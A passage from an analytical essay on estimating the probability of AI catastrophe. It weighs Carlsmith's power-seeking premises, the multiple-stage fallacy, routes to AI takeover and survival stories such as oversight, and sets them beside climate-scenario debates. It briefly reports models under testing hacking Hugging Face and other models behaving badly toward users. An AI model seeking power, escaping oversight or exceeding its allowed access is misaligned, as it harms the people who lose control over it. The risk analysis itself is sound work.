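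The disagreement is therefore mostly about what would follow a very large AI failure. Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, argues that few AI systems would be capable enough to do a trillion dollars of damage but not to kill everyone, so the world probably won't get a warning of that size. If one came, he expects people would waste it, as he thinks they wasted Covid. Carlsmith replies that the much smaller accidents at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island changed what people were willing to build. He thinks an AI that killed 50 million people before anyone stopped it could lead to research bans and intense international cooperation.

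The last two rows of the table show that nine of the ten reviewers gave an overall estimate close to the product of their probabilities for the premises. This is weak evidence that multiplying doesn't distort the answer, because most of them probably got their overall estimate by multiplying. The exception was Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*. His probabilities multiply to 44 percent, but his overall estimate was 65 percent.

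The superforecasters' median overall estimate was five times the product of their medians for the individual premises. Taking medians can produce such a gap even when no forecaster has made a mistake, so the gap doesn't prove that multiplying gives low answers. Suppose three forecasters consider two premises. The first gives them 20 and 90 percent, the second 90 and 20, and the third 20 and 20. Their products are 18, 18 and 4 percent, with a median of 18. But the median for each premise is 20 percent, and the product of those medians is only 4 percent. Some of the superforecasters' gap may have the same cause.

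Their answers also depended on wording. The same project gave a 40 percent chance of AGI by 2070 but an 80 percent chance of APS systems by then. Carlsmith doubts that the two definitions differ enough to explain the gap. He lowered his own estimate only slightly in response to the forecasters, partly because their accuracy on such long-range questions is unproven.

### What events since 2021 have changed

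Carlsmith's first two premises now look much more likely to be true than they did. AI systems plan and carry out long tasks, and by METR's estimate they already speed up AI research. It is debatable whether any current system has enough strategic awareness to count as an APS system, but 65 percent now looks too low a probability that one will become feasible in the next 44 years. Companies are also competing hard to sell AI agents, so the incentives to build APS systems are clear. Some other design could still be more useful by the time APS systems are feasible, which would make premise 2 false on a strict reading.

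If both premises are certain, the probabilities of the remaining four multiply to 9.9 percent. Carlsmith's estimate therefore almost doubles, even though no one has learned anything new about whether AI systems would seek power or whether people could stop them. The accurate early predictions in *AI 2027* have the same limit.

Faster progress may also affect premise 3. Carlsmith gave it only 40 percent partly because 50 years is a long time for researchers to learn how to control what AI systems aim for. If APS systems arrive in five years, that reason mostly no longer applies, and the conditional probability should rise. Soares likewise said he would give humanity much better odds if AGI arrived after 2070.

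Evidence from current models hasn't settled premise 3, because people interpret it in opposite ways. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog observed that existing models are nice and friendly, and expected further training of the same kind to work reasonably often. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, replied that several models have behaved badly towards users, and that the rest only look friendly because they are too weak to do serious harm. Mostly pleasant behaviour from weak systems can't easily settle this disagreement, because both views predict it.

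Premise 4 hasn't been tested at anything like the required scale. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face, which was one of the smaller failures that Carlsmith expected. He counted such failures as grounds for hope because people could respond to them, so the response will matter more to this premise than the hack itself. Events so far provide little evidence about premise 5, and only the loss of control could test premise 6.

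### Nate Silver's six stages

The usual objection to chains like Carlsmith's comes from an American election. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver put Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination at 2 percent. He listed six stages that Trump would have to survive. HotAir's *Donald Trump's six stages of doom* (2015) quotes his explanation that a 50 percent chance at each stage produces this estimate. Multiplying the six chances gives 1.6 percent, which rounds to 2.

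By late March 2016, Trump had passed the first four stages. Silver's method gave him a 25 percent chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets gave him 75 percent, according to *Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital. Trump won the nomination.

Silver himself decided that 2 percent was wrong, though one surprising result can't show that it was. *We didn’t just get unlucky* (2016), a MetaFilter post, quotes him as writing that 2 or 5 percent was too low but that 10 or 15 would have been "entirely appropriate". Raising the probability of each stage from 50 to 70 percent would have given 12 percent overall. Business Insider's *NATE SILVER: Why I 'screwed up' on Donald Trump* reports that he also admitted the early odds hadn't come from a statistical model.

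In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky used Silver's estimate as his main example of an error he thought was common, in which people list stages, assign each a probability, multiply, and get a small number for almost anything, including things that then happen. He made three criticisms, which need separate answers.

#### Failing to condition on earlier stages

The most serious charge is that people don't properly imagine the earlier stages having happened when they estimate the later ones. Suppose a jar holds jelly beans that are all red, all green or all blue, and each colour is equally likely. The chance that the first bean you take out is blue is one in three. The chance that the first ten are all blue is also one in three, because if the first bean is blue, the others must be too. Multiplying one third by itself ten times gives 1 in 59,049, which is far too low because it ignores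 what the first bean's colour tells you about the rest.

Trump's stages were a little like the beans, because a candidate who survives months of scrutiny and then wins early primaries is probably stronger than the experts thought, and that strength will help him later. Yudkowsky adds that even people who know they should condition on the earlier stages adjust their estimates too little, because an imagined surprise changes their minds less than a real one.

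The stages of an AI catastrophe can share a cause in the same way. Suppose the world is equally likely to be careful or careless with AI. In a careful world, a trillion-dollar failure has a 10 percent chance of happening and, if it happens, a 10 percent chance of growing into a loss of control. In a careless world, both chances are 70 percent. Each chance averages 40 percent across the two worlds, and multiplying these averages gives 16 percent. The correct answer is 25 percent, the average of 1 percent in the careful world and 49 percent in the careless one. A trillion-dollar failure would be strong evidence that the world was careless, so the chance of the next stage should rise from 40 to 62.5 percent.

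But conditioning can also lower the later probabilities. A trillion-dollar failure would reveal carelessness, but it would also be frightening and might push governments to act. RCP8.5 left out this kind of reaction by design. Governments have decades to react to warming but might have only weeks to react to an AI failure. Whether the fear or the carelessness matters more is an empirical question, so conditioning badly does not always make the final estimate too low.

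#### Treating optional stages as required

Another charge is that people list stages the outcome doesn't need. Silver's sixth stage was an "Endgame" at the party convention, but Trump won enough delegates beforehand to avoid a fight there. Removing that stage only raises the product from 1.6 to 3.1 percent, and Yudkowsky agreed that this error wasn't critical in Silver's case.

Multiplying the probabilities of the stages in one scenario can underestimate the probability of its outcome, because other scenarios may lead to the same outcome. For example, a sceptic could have multiplied the probabilities of RCP8.5's huge population, slow income growth and expensive renewable energy, and concluded that forcing of 8.5 watts per square metre was nearly impossible. That calculation would have left out the path in SSP5-8.5, which later reached the same forcing in a world that was growing rapidly richer.

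#### Avoiding probabilities near 1

The third charge is that people prefer middling probabilities. Suppose a commuter arrives at work on time nine days in ten. If we split her morning into ten steps, from waking up to reaching the office, each step must go right about 99 percent of the time. Someone who cautiously gives each step 95 percent will conclude that she is on time only about six days in ten.

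The markets' figure for Trump corresponded to roughly 80 and 90 percent for his last two stages. Yudkowsky thought that people who had read about the dangers of overconfidence would be especially reluctant to give numbers this high. According to Soares, people who try to look reasonably uncertain about each of n steps will end up with an overall probability near 1 in 2ⁿ, whatever the subject. That is 12.5 percent for three steps and 1.6 percent for six.

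Splitting an outcome into many steps makes it look unlikely, including when the outcome is survival. Harms imagines somebody who divides the next hundred years into single years and gives humanity a 99 percent chance of surviving superintelligent AI in each. That seems optimistic for any one year, but it implies a 63 percent chance that humanity dies within the century.

### In defence of multiplying

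The chain rule is a theorem, so multiplying correct conditional probabilities can't be a fallacy. One reader of Yudkowsky's post on the "multiple-stage fallacy" asked whether the fallacy was using stages at all or making the mistakes he listed. The question is fair, because critics can use the name to dismiss an argument without finding a mistake in it. Yudkowsky encouraged this by ending his post with the advice not to use the method.

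Carlsmith replies that an argument with only one or two premises can hide how much has to happen for its conclusion to be true. In his exchange with Soares, he gave the example of predicting that next New Year's Day you will be struck by lightning while a shark eats you, shortly after you win the lottery. Anyone estimating the probability of this should count the separate parts. He also says that showing a bias in one method doesn't make another method better.

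Jeff Kaufman had a more personal reason to object, since Yudkowsky had called his estimate of whether cryonics (freezing dead people in the hope of reviving them later) would work "absolutely ridiculous and egregious". In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman answers that he wanted cryonics to work and would have signed up if his model's estimate had reached a threshold he set before building it. He thinks the method forces people to work through a question they would otherwise answer by feel. A commenter who had taken part in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, recalled that its best forecasters broke questions into stages "all the time". This is only one person's memory, but the critics have so far offered little more than a few examples.

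Experiments give a better reason to multiply. Bar-Hillel (1973), in *On the Subjective Probability of Compound Events*, asked people to choose between a gamble on a single event and a gamble on a combination of events. She found that people judge the probability of a combination to be too close to the probability of its parts, so they overestimate the chance that several things will all happen and underestimate the chance that at least one will. For example, if a bag of marbles is 90 percent red and you return each marble after drawing it, the chance of seven reds in a row is only 48 percent, but the 90 percent chance on each draw makes it seem higher.

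The conjunction fallacy that Tversky and Kahneman later described is a more extreme version of this error. In *The Subjective Probability of Conjunctions*, Beyth-Marom (1981) studied the tendency further, including for one-off events and causally linked events, and suggested that people use several strategies to judge combinations. The stages of an AI catastrophe are more like these events than like repeated draws.

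These findings don't contradict Yudkowsky, because he describes a different mistake. Bar-Hillel's participants judged a combination as a whole and tended to judge it too likely. Yudkowsky criticizes people who judge the parts and then multiply numbers that are too close to the middle. Someone estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe risks one mistake or the other, depending on the method, so it makes sense to use both methods and investigate if the answers differ a lot, as Kokotajlo's did.

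Bentham's Bulldog shows how hard it is to be sure of avoiding the second mistake. He multiplied five stages, starting with a 90 percent chance that somebody builds superintelligent agents:

0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.026

The two 30 percent figures are the chance that ordinary training fails to make the AI safe, and the chance that better methods then fail too. Bentham's Bulldog knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and said that he had conditioned each stage on the ones before. Harms replied that saying so is not enough. The two figures are worth checking because, if ordinary training has failed, the problem is probably harder than Bentham's Bulldog expected, and the better methods are then more likely to fail as well. If the second figure should be 60 percent, his answer doubles to 5.2 percent.

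### Which charges hold against Carlsmith

Carlsmith discussed all three charges in his report. He correctly made every premise conditional on the earlier ones, but his estimate for premise 5 probably didn't take enough account of them. When Soares argued that an AI able to do a trillion dollars of damage would usually be able to do far worse, Carlsmith replied that he had been considering revising the premise to reflect a stronger link between the two. Raising its probability from 40 to 60 percent would raise the product of his original estimates to 7.7 percent.

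He didn't accept that all the stages share one hidden cause. He wrote that how hard it is to make AI safe seems largely unrelated to how soon AI arrives or how well governments respond. That is right about the difficulty itself, which is fixed by how minds and training work. But the claim holds less well for whether people overcome the difficulty in time, because that depends on how long they have.

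The objection that some stages are optional is correct, though Carlsmith acknowledged this when he called his figure a lower bound. He added a percentage point or two for cases where, for example, somebody builds an APS system out of curiosity, without strong incentives, or deploys one by accident. Premises 4 and 5 are much harder to avoid, since any AI that permanently took power from humanity would almost certainly do a trillion dollars of damage in the process.

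Carlsmith tried to guard against the tendency to choose middling probabilities by restating the argument with three premises, at 65, 35 and 20 percent. The product was again about 5 percent. If he had been choosing numbers near 50 percent at every step, the shorter version should have come out near 12.5 percent. But he had deliberately kept his numbers consistent across versions, so the agreement proves very little, and he did not claim much for it. His 80 percent for strong incentives is a clearer sign of the problem. It now looks as if it should have been close to 100, and that mistake lowered his product by about a fifth.

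Soares tested the effect on himself. He got 77 percent with three premises and 69 percent when he quickly filled in all six, so splitting the argument further lowered his answer by eight percentage points even though he was watching for the problem. This was one person's informal test, but it suggests the bias is moderate rather than overwhelming.

The number of stages is partly a matter of taste. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) covers nearly the same argument but divides it differently, with separate claims for an AI having the wrong goals and for its seeking power to achieve them. A sound estimate shouldn't change much when someone splits the same argument into different stages.

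Soares also objected that Carlsmith had treated only catastrophe as requiring several things to happen together. He sketched the reverse, in which humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem is fairly easy and researchers take it seriously. He assigned these chances of 50, 75 and 60 percent, purely as an illustration, which puts survival at 22.5 percent. Lifland similarly complained, in *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, that Carlsmith asked how humanity might avoid a catastrophe rather than how it might reach a point where one is very unlikely. But the stages in Soares's sketch aren't all necessary either. As Carlsmith replied, there is surely some chance of surviving with less than 20 years to prepare, or with a research community that isn't very competent.

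We can estimate how much the fallacy explains by treating the first two premises as certain and raising premise 5 to 60 percent. Carlsmith's product then rises to about 15 percent, three times his original answer, though much of that increase comes from events since 2021 and not from any fault in his method. Reaching Soares's 77 percent would require raising premises 3, 4 and 5 to around 93 percent each. Someone could defend those numbers only by arguing that safe AI is that hard to build and that people would fail to respond to a disaster. Bales, D’Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed the arguments on both questions and advised readers to treat the case for catastrophe as "aiming at plausibility rather than very high probability or proof".

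## Counting separate routes to the same catastrophe

Carlsmith's six premises describe one route to disaster, and people more worried than he was often reply that there are many others. How much these add to the overall risk depends on how the routes are related, which most published lists leave out.

### Five routes at 3 percent each

If any one of several independent routes is enough for a catastrophe, people avoid it only when every route fails. To get the probability of catastrophe, we multiply the chances of failure and subtract the result from 1:

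P(catastrophe) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

For five routes at 3 percent each, this gives 1 − 0.97⁵, or about 14 percent.

The answer changes if the routes are not independent. A wedding on a small island might need five deliveries, each with a 3 percent chance of not arriving. If they come on five boats that break down independently, there is a 14 percent chance that at least one delivery will be missing. If they all come on one ferry, which the operator cancels on 3 percent of days, the chance is only 3 percent, because either all five arrive or none do.

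The chance that at least one delivery fails can also be slightly higher than 14 percent. Say the boats never break down, but the five suppliers take turns employing the same skipper, who oversleeps on 15 percent of mornings. Each supplier has him a fifth of the time, so each delivery still fails 3 percent of the time, but no two fail on the same day. Because the failures are mutually exclusive, we can add their probabilities to get 15 percent.

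In any disjunctive model, the total probability is at least that of the most likely route and at most the sum of all the routes' probabilities. When these probabilities are small, the total is nearly the same whether the routes are independent or mutually exclusive, but a shared cause makes a large difference.

Routes to an AI catastrophe usually share a requirement. Suppose that five routes all need an AI far more capable than today's, that there is a 10 percent chance of someone building it, and that each route would then have an independent 30 percent chance of leading to catastrophe. Each route has a 3 percent chance overall, and the chance of catastrophe by at least one of them is 0.1 × (1 − 0.7⁵), or 8.3 percent. Fifty more routes of the same kind couldn't raise that total above 10 percent. A list of routes is therefore little help in estimating the total risk unless readers know how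 far the routes overlap.

### What the published lists contain

*Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (Sotala, 2018) lists alternatives for several steps on the way to catastrophe. For example, an AI might become dangerous by rapidly improving itself or by gaining one crucial ability, such as hacking. It might then escape its makers' control, or they might deliberately release it because that was more profitable. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks refuting one scenario refutes the danger. But the number of scenarios grows quickly when the alternatives combine. Three ways of becoming dangerous and two ways of getting free make six combinations, but these are not six separate chances of catastrophe, because closing off one way of getting free removes three of them.

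Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, classify the ways AI could lead to the killing of all or almost all humans. They first ask whether anybody intended to kill and, if so, whether the intention belonged to a state, an institution, a few individuals or an AI. With unintended killing, that makes five categories, and any such event must fall into at least one. To prevent double counting, they assign each event to the first category that fits, so anyone with a probability for each category could add the five together.

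They give a story for each category but no probabilities. In the story about unintended catastrophe, robots gain legal rights and come to dominate the economy, and people starve after solar panels replace farmland. In the story about states, automated drone fleets retaliate against each other until the war kills almost everyone. In the story about institutions, a robotics company releases a pathogen while fighting its own government.

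Although the categories don't overlap, some of the stories share a cause. The stories about robot citizens, the robotics company and an AI that does the killing all involve robots that can run mines and factories without people. If such robots turned out to be much harder to build than expected, all three stories would become less likely. The classification is also complete only for killing. Critch and Tsimerman leave out extinction through falling birth rates, and their categories don't cover a future in which people survive but permanently lose power, which Carlsmith counted as a catastrophe.

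In 2026 participants in AI Safety Camp, a research training programme, built an interactive map on which users set the probabilities themselves. It first separates catastrophes that AI makes more likely from those it doesn't. It then asks whether the danger comes mostly from one AI or from several, whether a single dominant AI understands what an existential catastrophe is, and whether it expects to cause one. At each split, the map combines the branches like this:

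P(catastrophe) = P(branch 1) × P(catastrophe given branch 1) + P(branch 2) × P(catastrophe given branch 2)

A user might think there is a 60 percent chance that one AI dominates, with a 10 percent risk of catastrophe if it does, and a 40 percent chance that several AIs matter, with a 15 percent risk if they do. Each branch contributes 6 percent, so the total risk is 12 percent. The makers describe the branches as both independent and mutually exclusive. Possible events can't be both, because learning that one has happened rules out the others. The addition only requires them to be exclusive.

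The map's best feature is that two people can enter their own numbers and see which disagreement accounts for most of the gap between their totals. Building it also helped the participants notice a route they had neglected, in which a powerful AI with good aims makes a terrible mistake.

One participant doubted the whole exercise and built a different version. The participant argued that some claims in arguments about AI catastrophe are really definitions. If "sufficiently capable" AI means AI that develops goals of its own, it is pointless to ask how likely such AI is to develop them. The participant also complained that the team's early tree treated the world around the AI as an afterthought, although harm becomes permanent only when it exceeds people's ability to correct it. This second complaint matters for counting routes because nearly all of them depend on how well people respond,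 so a poor response makes them more likely at the same time.

### Checking the routes one at a time

In *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, describes a more sceptical approach. His team started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it. The team asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try.

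Nuclear war failed the test because the world has a little over 12,000 warheads, too few to hit everybody directly or irradiate all usable farmland. Burning the most fuel-rich places on Earth would also produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs. A single pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. Pandemics still passed, because the team judged that somebody could probably design a combination of pathogens with nearly 100 percent lethality.

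This is much better than a list of frightening possibilities, because it tests each route by trying to rule it out. But checking routes separately can miss their combined effect. If a nuclear war killed 99 percent of people, 80 million would remain. If a pathogen then killed 99.99 percent of those, 8,000 would remain, close to the minimum that Vermeer mentions. The figure of 8,000 is probably too low, since survivors of a nuclear war would be scattered and harder to infect. Still, neither event alone would cause extinction, so the formula for independent routes would give each a probability of zero.

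Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* makes a different objection, that an AI that had taken control could order some people to kill others, or have them make weapons under false pretences, and would be in no hurry because nobody could take control back. If that is right, the number of ways to kill people hardly affects the risk. Someone who gives loss of control a 10 percent chance, and extinction a 90 percent chance once control is lost, gets a 9 percent risk of extinction whether the AI has three methods or three hundred. Vermeer's findings would then matter most for assessing the threat from terrorists, who don't control the world and need a method that works quickly.

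### Survival as the outcome with many routes

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, list ways for humanity to survive. They describe four survival stories:

- Technical plateau: the science proves too hard, so nobody ever builds an extremely powerful AI.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research.
- Alignment: extremely powerful AI systems exist, but their goals don't lead them to destroy us.
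- Oversight: some of them do have such goals, but people reliably detect and disable them.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. By "destroyed" they mean extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, or the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. They consider the next few thousand years, a far longer period than Carlsmith's. If sᵢ is the chance that a story comes true, given that the earlier ones have failed, then:

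P(destroyed) = (1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × (1 − s₃) × (1 − s₄)

If each story has a 50 percent chance of failing, the chance that all four fail is 0.5⁴, or about 6 percent. If each has a 90 percent chance of failing, it is 0.9⁴, or about 66 percent. Cappelen and colleagues work through the estimates of several imaginary people, which the table gives in percent.

| Chance that the story succeeds | Strong optimist | Moderate optimist | Alignment fan | Cultural plateau fan | Pessimist |
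|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 90 | 50 | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Cultural plateau | 90 | 50 | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| Alignment | 90 | 50 | 50 | 20 | 10 |
| Oversight | 90 | 50 | 40 | 10 | 10 |
| Humanity destroyed | 0.01 | 6.25 | 21.6 | 47.9 | 65.6 |

The pessimist's chance of destruction is 6,561 times the strong optimist's. Cappelen and colleagues mistakenly apply this ratio to the chances of survival, which are 34 percent for the pessimist and 99.99 percent for the optimist, a ratio of only about three. A disagreement can therefore look much larger when we compare chances of destruction than when we compare chances of survival.

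They hope that focusing on survival will shift the burden of proof to sceptics, who would then have to explain how humanity will survive. That is a reasonable thing to ask of them, but the calculation is the same kind as Carlsmith's. He multiplied the chances that six premises were true, and if any one of them is false, that is a survival story. Soares did change the calculation. In his sketch, survival needed several things to go right, and he multiplied the chances of those instead.

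Any event can be described disjunctively or conjunctively. "At least one route to catastrophe succeeds" means the same as "not every route fails". If five independent routes each have a 3 percent chance of success, the chance of catastrophe is 14 percent. Describing them instead as five barriers that each hold 97 percent of the time gives an 86 percent chance of survival, which is the same result. Calling AI risk "disjunctive" or "conjunctive" therefore doesn't establish how large it is. That requires arguing about the probability of each route and how the routes are related.

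The argument's form can still affect the numbers people choose. Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the chance of destruction is significant, "say at least 5%". Their moderate optimist's estimate is just above that, and adding one more survival story with an even chance of success would lower it to about 3 percent. They mention candidates, such as a stable conflict among several hostile AIs that leaves none of them able to destroy us, but treat these as special cases of the four already listed. Maybe none deserves a probability near 50 percent, but the result still depends partly on how many stories are listed, just as Carlsmith's depended partly on the number of stages.

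They also give a simpler calculation. If the two plateaus together have at most an 80 percent chance of saving us, then alignment and oversight together must have at least a 75 percent chance of doing so to keep the chance of destruction below 5 percent. They call this a strong attitude for an optimist. It sounds less strong when split between the two stories, because a 50 percent chance that alignment succeeds, and a 50 percent chance that oversight succeeds if alignment fails, add up to 75 percent.

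### When survival stories affect each other

Each estimate in the table assumes that the earlier stories have failed, so the method allows for overlap, but overlap is easy to forget when choosing the numbers. Cappelen and colleagues describe the challenges to the four stories as structurally independent, but later acknowledge that the challenges to alignment and oversight overlap. AI systems in conflict with humanity would be harder both to align and to control. If the moderate optimist lowered the estimate for oversight from 50 to 25 percent for this reason, the chance of destruction would rise from 6.25 to 9.4 percent.

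Stories can also make each other less likely. Cappelen and colleagues imagine an AI in 2030 that could destroy a small city, until a safety technology stops it. Because the city survives, nobody bans further research, and in 2040 a more powerful AI gets past the old technology and destroys humanity. Better oversight has made a ban less likely, so improving one barrier won't always reduce the total risk by as much as the multiplication suggests. They also say that preventing a particular accident may barely change the chance of a ban, and the example doesn't justify allowing a city to be destroyed.

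Cappelen and colleagues' doubts about oversight concern repeated risks, which accumulate unless they are perfectly correlated. A 0.1 percent chance of destruction every year adds up to 95 percent over 3,000 years. The total stays much smaller if people get better at safety fast enough. For example, a risk of 1 percent in the first century that halves in each later century never adds up to more than 2 percent. They expect new capabilities to keep outpacing old safety methods, so that dangerous periods recur. That is possible, but it depends on how fast capabilities and safety methods improve over millennia, and nobody has good evidence about that.

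### How a list changes the estimate

Engineers use diagrams called fault trees to list the ways a system can fail, and people's estimates depend on which branches they see. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed this in *Fault Trees* (1978) by asking people to divide the cases in which a car won't start among branches such as the battery and the fuel system, plus one for "all other problems". People who saw the full tree put about 8 percent of cases under "other".

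A second group saw a tree without the branches for the starting system, the ignition and vandalism. Those causes now belonged under "other", so judging by the first group's answers, that branch should have received about 47 percent, but it received 14 percent. Experienced mechanics were also insensitive to the missing branches. In another test, people judged a branch more important when the researchers split it into two.

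Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler (1994) offered a general explanation in *Support Theory*. They proposed that people judge descriptions of events, and that each description has a certain amount of support, s, which is roughly the strength of the evidence it brings to mind. The judged probability of A rather than B is then:

P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

People usually judge an event to be more likely when its parts are spelled out, even though the event stays the same. In one study, people judged that 58 percent of deaths in the United States came from natural causes. When others judged heart disease, cancer and all other natural causes separately, their average answers were 22, 18 and 33 percent, which add up to 73 percent.

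This could change an estimate of AI risk. Suppose that for one person, "AI catastrophe" has a support of 1 and "no catastrophe" a support of 9, which makes their P(doom) 10 percent. If a list of routes to catastrophe doubles the first number, P(doom) rises to 2/11, or about 18 percent. If a list of survival stories doubles the second number instead, P(doom) falls to 1/19, or about 5 percent. These invented figures show how two people who agree on the facts could reach very different estimates.

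Critch and Tsimerman's classification has four branches for intended killing and only one for unintended killing. The fault-tree results suggest that this will lead readers to give too much weight to intention, although the unintended route may be more likely. The survival stories have a related weakness. Cappelen and colleagues say readers could add an entry for "other survival stories", but people would probably give it too little weight, just as they underestimated the car's other problems.

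People who see no list forget possibilities, as the car experiment shows, so leaving out the lists wouldn't make their judgement neutral. It would be better to show one group a list of routes to catastrophe, with survival as a single line, and show another group the reverse. If the groups put the chance of catastrophe at 18 and 5 percent, we would know that much of the estimate came from the wording.

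### Reaching the old warming by another route

RCP8.5 was one route to more than 4°C of warming, but its emissions are now considered implausible. Lower emissions could still cause that much warming if the climate responds more strongly than expected, or if people are still emitting carbon dioxide long after 2100. In September 2026, climate writers disagreed about how much these two routes matter.

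Dessler objected to a proposal to remove RCP8.5 and SSP5-8.5 from the US National Climate Assessment. He argued that the temperatures they produce are plausible even if their emissions are not. He ran the same simple climate model as Hausfather, also with 841 settings, under both SSP5-8.5 and SSP2-4.5, an older scenario whose emissions are close to those of the new medium scenario. By 2100, 0.5 percent of the SSP2-4.5 runs were warmer than the median SSP5-8.5 run.

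Moderate emissions could still cause as much warming as the median SSP5-8.5 run, but that much warming is about a hundred times less likely than under SSP5-8.5. Half of the SSP5-8.5 runs are warmer than their median by definition, while the evidence that moderate emissions could cause this much warming comes from roughly four runs out of 841. Those runs are worth studying for anyone designing a sea wall, but they don't justify using SSP5-8.5 to represent the usual effect of moderate emissions.

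Dessler accepts that researchers could study the worst case by running sensitive climate models with moderate emissions. He defends the old scenarios because few such studies exist, while a great many are based on RCP8.5. He also counted 113 mentions of the two scenarios in the current assessment, published in 2023, and found that it never calls either one business as usual. That is a good answer to the charge that this assessment misled people.

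However, one scenario is an imperfect stand-in for another, because two worlds at the same temperature can differ in other ways. Oceans become more acidic as carbon dioxide builds up, so at equal warming they would be less acidic under moderate emissions. Pielke (2026), in *Is the New HIGH Climate Scenario Plausible?*, points out that economists and people planning for climate change also rely on a scenario's assumptions about population, income and technology. A study that combines RCP8.5's warming with its population of 12 billion tells us less about a world that warmed as much for other reasons.

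The other route depends on time. In their *New York Times* article, Wallace-Wells and Hausfather put the chance of 3°C under today's policies at about 50 percent by 2100 and 75 percent by 2150, and the chance of more than 4°C by 2150 at about 25 percent. They wrote that worst-case warming "remains very much on the table". Hausfather (2026), in *My new NYT op-ed on climate change risk*, puts the chance of passing 4°C at about 30 percent. Under the new high scenario, he puts the chance of 4°C by 2150 at about 70 percent and of 5°C at 30 percent.

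Pielke called this a "Trojan Horse" for bringing RCP8.5 back. His main objection is that the models of energy and the economy stop at 2100. The scenarios' designers extended the emissions beyond that date to study how the oceans and ice sheets respond over centuries, and they say these extensions are "decoupled" from the energy models. The medium scenario's extension adds about 1,300 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide between 2100 and 2150. The high scenario's extension brings total emissions by 2150 to nearly the level RCP8.5 reached by 2100.

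Pielke is right that nobody has modelled the policies and technologies of 2150. The 25 percent is the chance of passing 4°C if emissions follow a path that the designers simply specified, and Hausfather drops that condition when he calls it the odds on "the path we are on today". But Pielke is wrong to say that the article gives 3°C a 75 percent likelihood "this century", because the passage he quotes gives it about even odds by 2100.

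The matching totals also don't show that RCP8.5 has returned. RCP8.5 was implausible because coal use had to grow so fast, and a slower path to the same total needs much less coal each year. Pielke finds the new high scenario's coal use plausible, at one and a half times today's level in 2100. He has more serious doubts about the carbon released per unit of energy, which has fallen by an average of 0.4 percent a year since 1900 but stops falling in the scenario after 2050. If those doubts are justified, the extension to 2150 is even harder to believe, because its emissions are still rising 125 years from now.

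To turn these conditional figures into a forecast, somebody would have to give each emissions path a probability. For example, a person might give the medium path a 50 percent chance and the high path 10 percent, and assume that warming never passes 4°C on any other path. Using 25 percent for the medium path, the chance of passing 4°C by 2150 would be:

0.5 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.195

With Hausfather's 30 percent, the total would be 22 percent. Someone who thinks emissions will fall steadily might give the medium path 15 percent and the high one 1 percent, for a total of about 4.5 percent. Most of the disagreement is again about what people will do. The climate routes can be compared on a common scale because each ends in a temperature that the same climate model can calculate. The routes to an AI catastrophe have no such scale, so people can much more easily count the same danger twice.

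Ruling out one route should change the estimate, though, even if others remain open. With five independent routes at 3 percent each, ruling one out lowers the total from 14.1 to 11.5 percent. But the total may not fall at all if the remaining routes could do the same damage whenever the first could. When critics refute one AI scenario, people who still expect a catastrophe can reasonably point to the others, but they should also say how much of their original estimate came from the refuted one.

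## Motives and the choice of scenario

*Motivated choice* means selecting a scenario because its conclusion is useful rather than because the evidence favours it. People invite suspicion that they have something to gain when they keep defending a scenario after critics have found serious faults in it, or when they attack only the scenarios they dislike.

From the outside, a motivated choice of scenario can look the same as one made for harmless reasons. Suppose the café owner plans next year around a 40 percent fall in takings. She may have picked that figure to frighten her landlord into cutting the rent, which would be motivated choice. But she could have produced the same spreadsheet for other reasons. She may want to learn which of her costs change with sales, which is easier to see with a big fall. She may have used 40 percent last year and want to compare the two plans, or she may want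 to know whether the café could survive a terrible year.

### Why researchers kept using RCP8.5

In *How Climate Scenarios Lost Touch With Reality*, Pielke and Ritchie (2021) counted more than 8,500 papers from the start of 2020 to mid-June 2021 that used RCP8.5 or SSP5-8.5. Pielke estimates that roughly 20 new studies a day used these scenarios in early 2020 and 30 a day in early 2026, long after Hausfather and Peters asked their colleagues to stop treating the worst case as the most likely outcome.

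Comparing those two rates overstates the growth, because the earlier one covers only RCP8.5 and the later one includes its successor. For RCP8.5 alone, the 2021 count works out at about 14 papers a day, and Pielke's count of 7,500 papers since the start of 2025 at about 15. Researchers were using RCP8.5 about as often as before, which is still surprising for a scenario that had lost so much credibility.

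Official reports also relied on RCP8.5. By Pielke's figures, it made up about a third of all references to the four pathways in the IPCC's Fifth Assessment, nearly 60 percent in its special report on oceans and ice, and more than half in the 2018 US assessment. An even split between the four pathways would give each a quarter. But the ocean report mainly compared RCP8.5 with the lowest pathway, and the US assessment mainly compared it with RCP4.5, so an even split in those two reports would be closer to half. The number of mentions is therefore less puzzling than why the reports' authors kept choosing RCP8.5 as one of the two pathways to compare.

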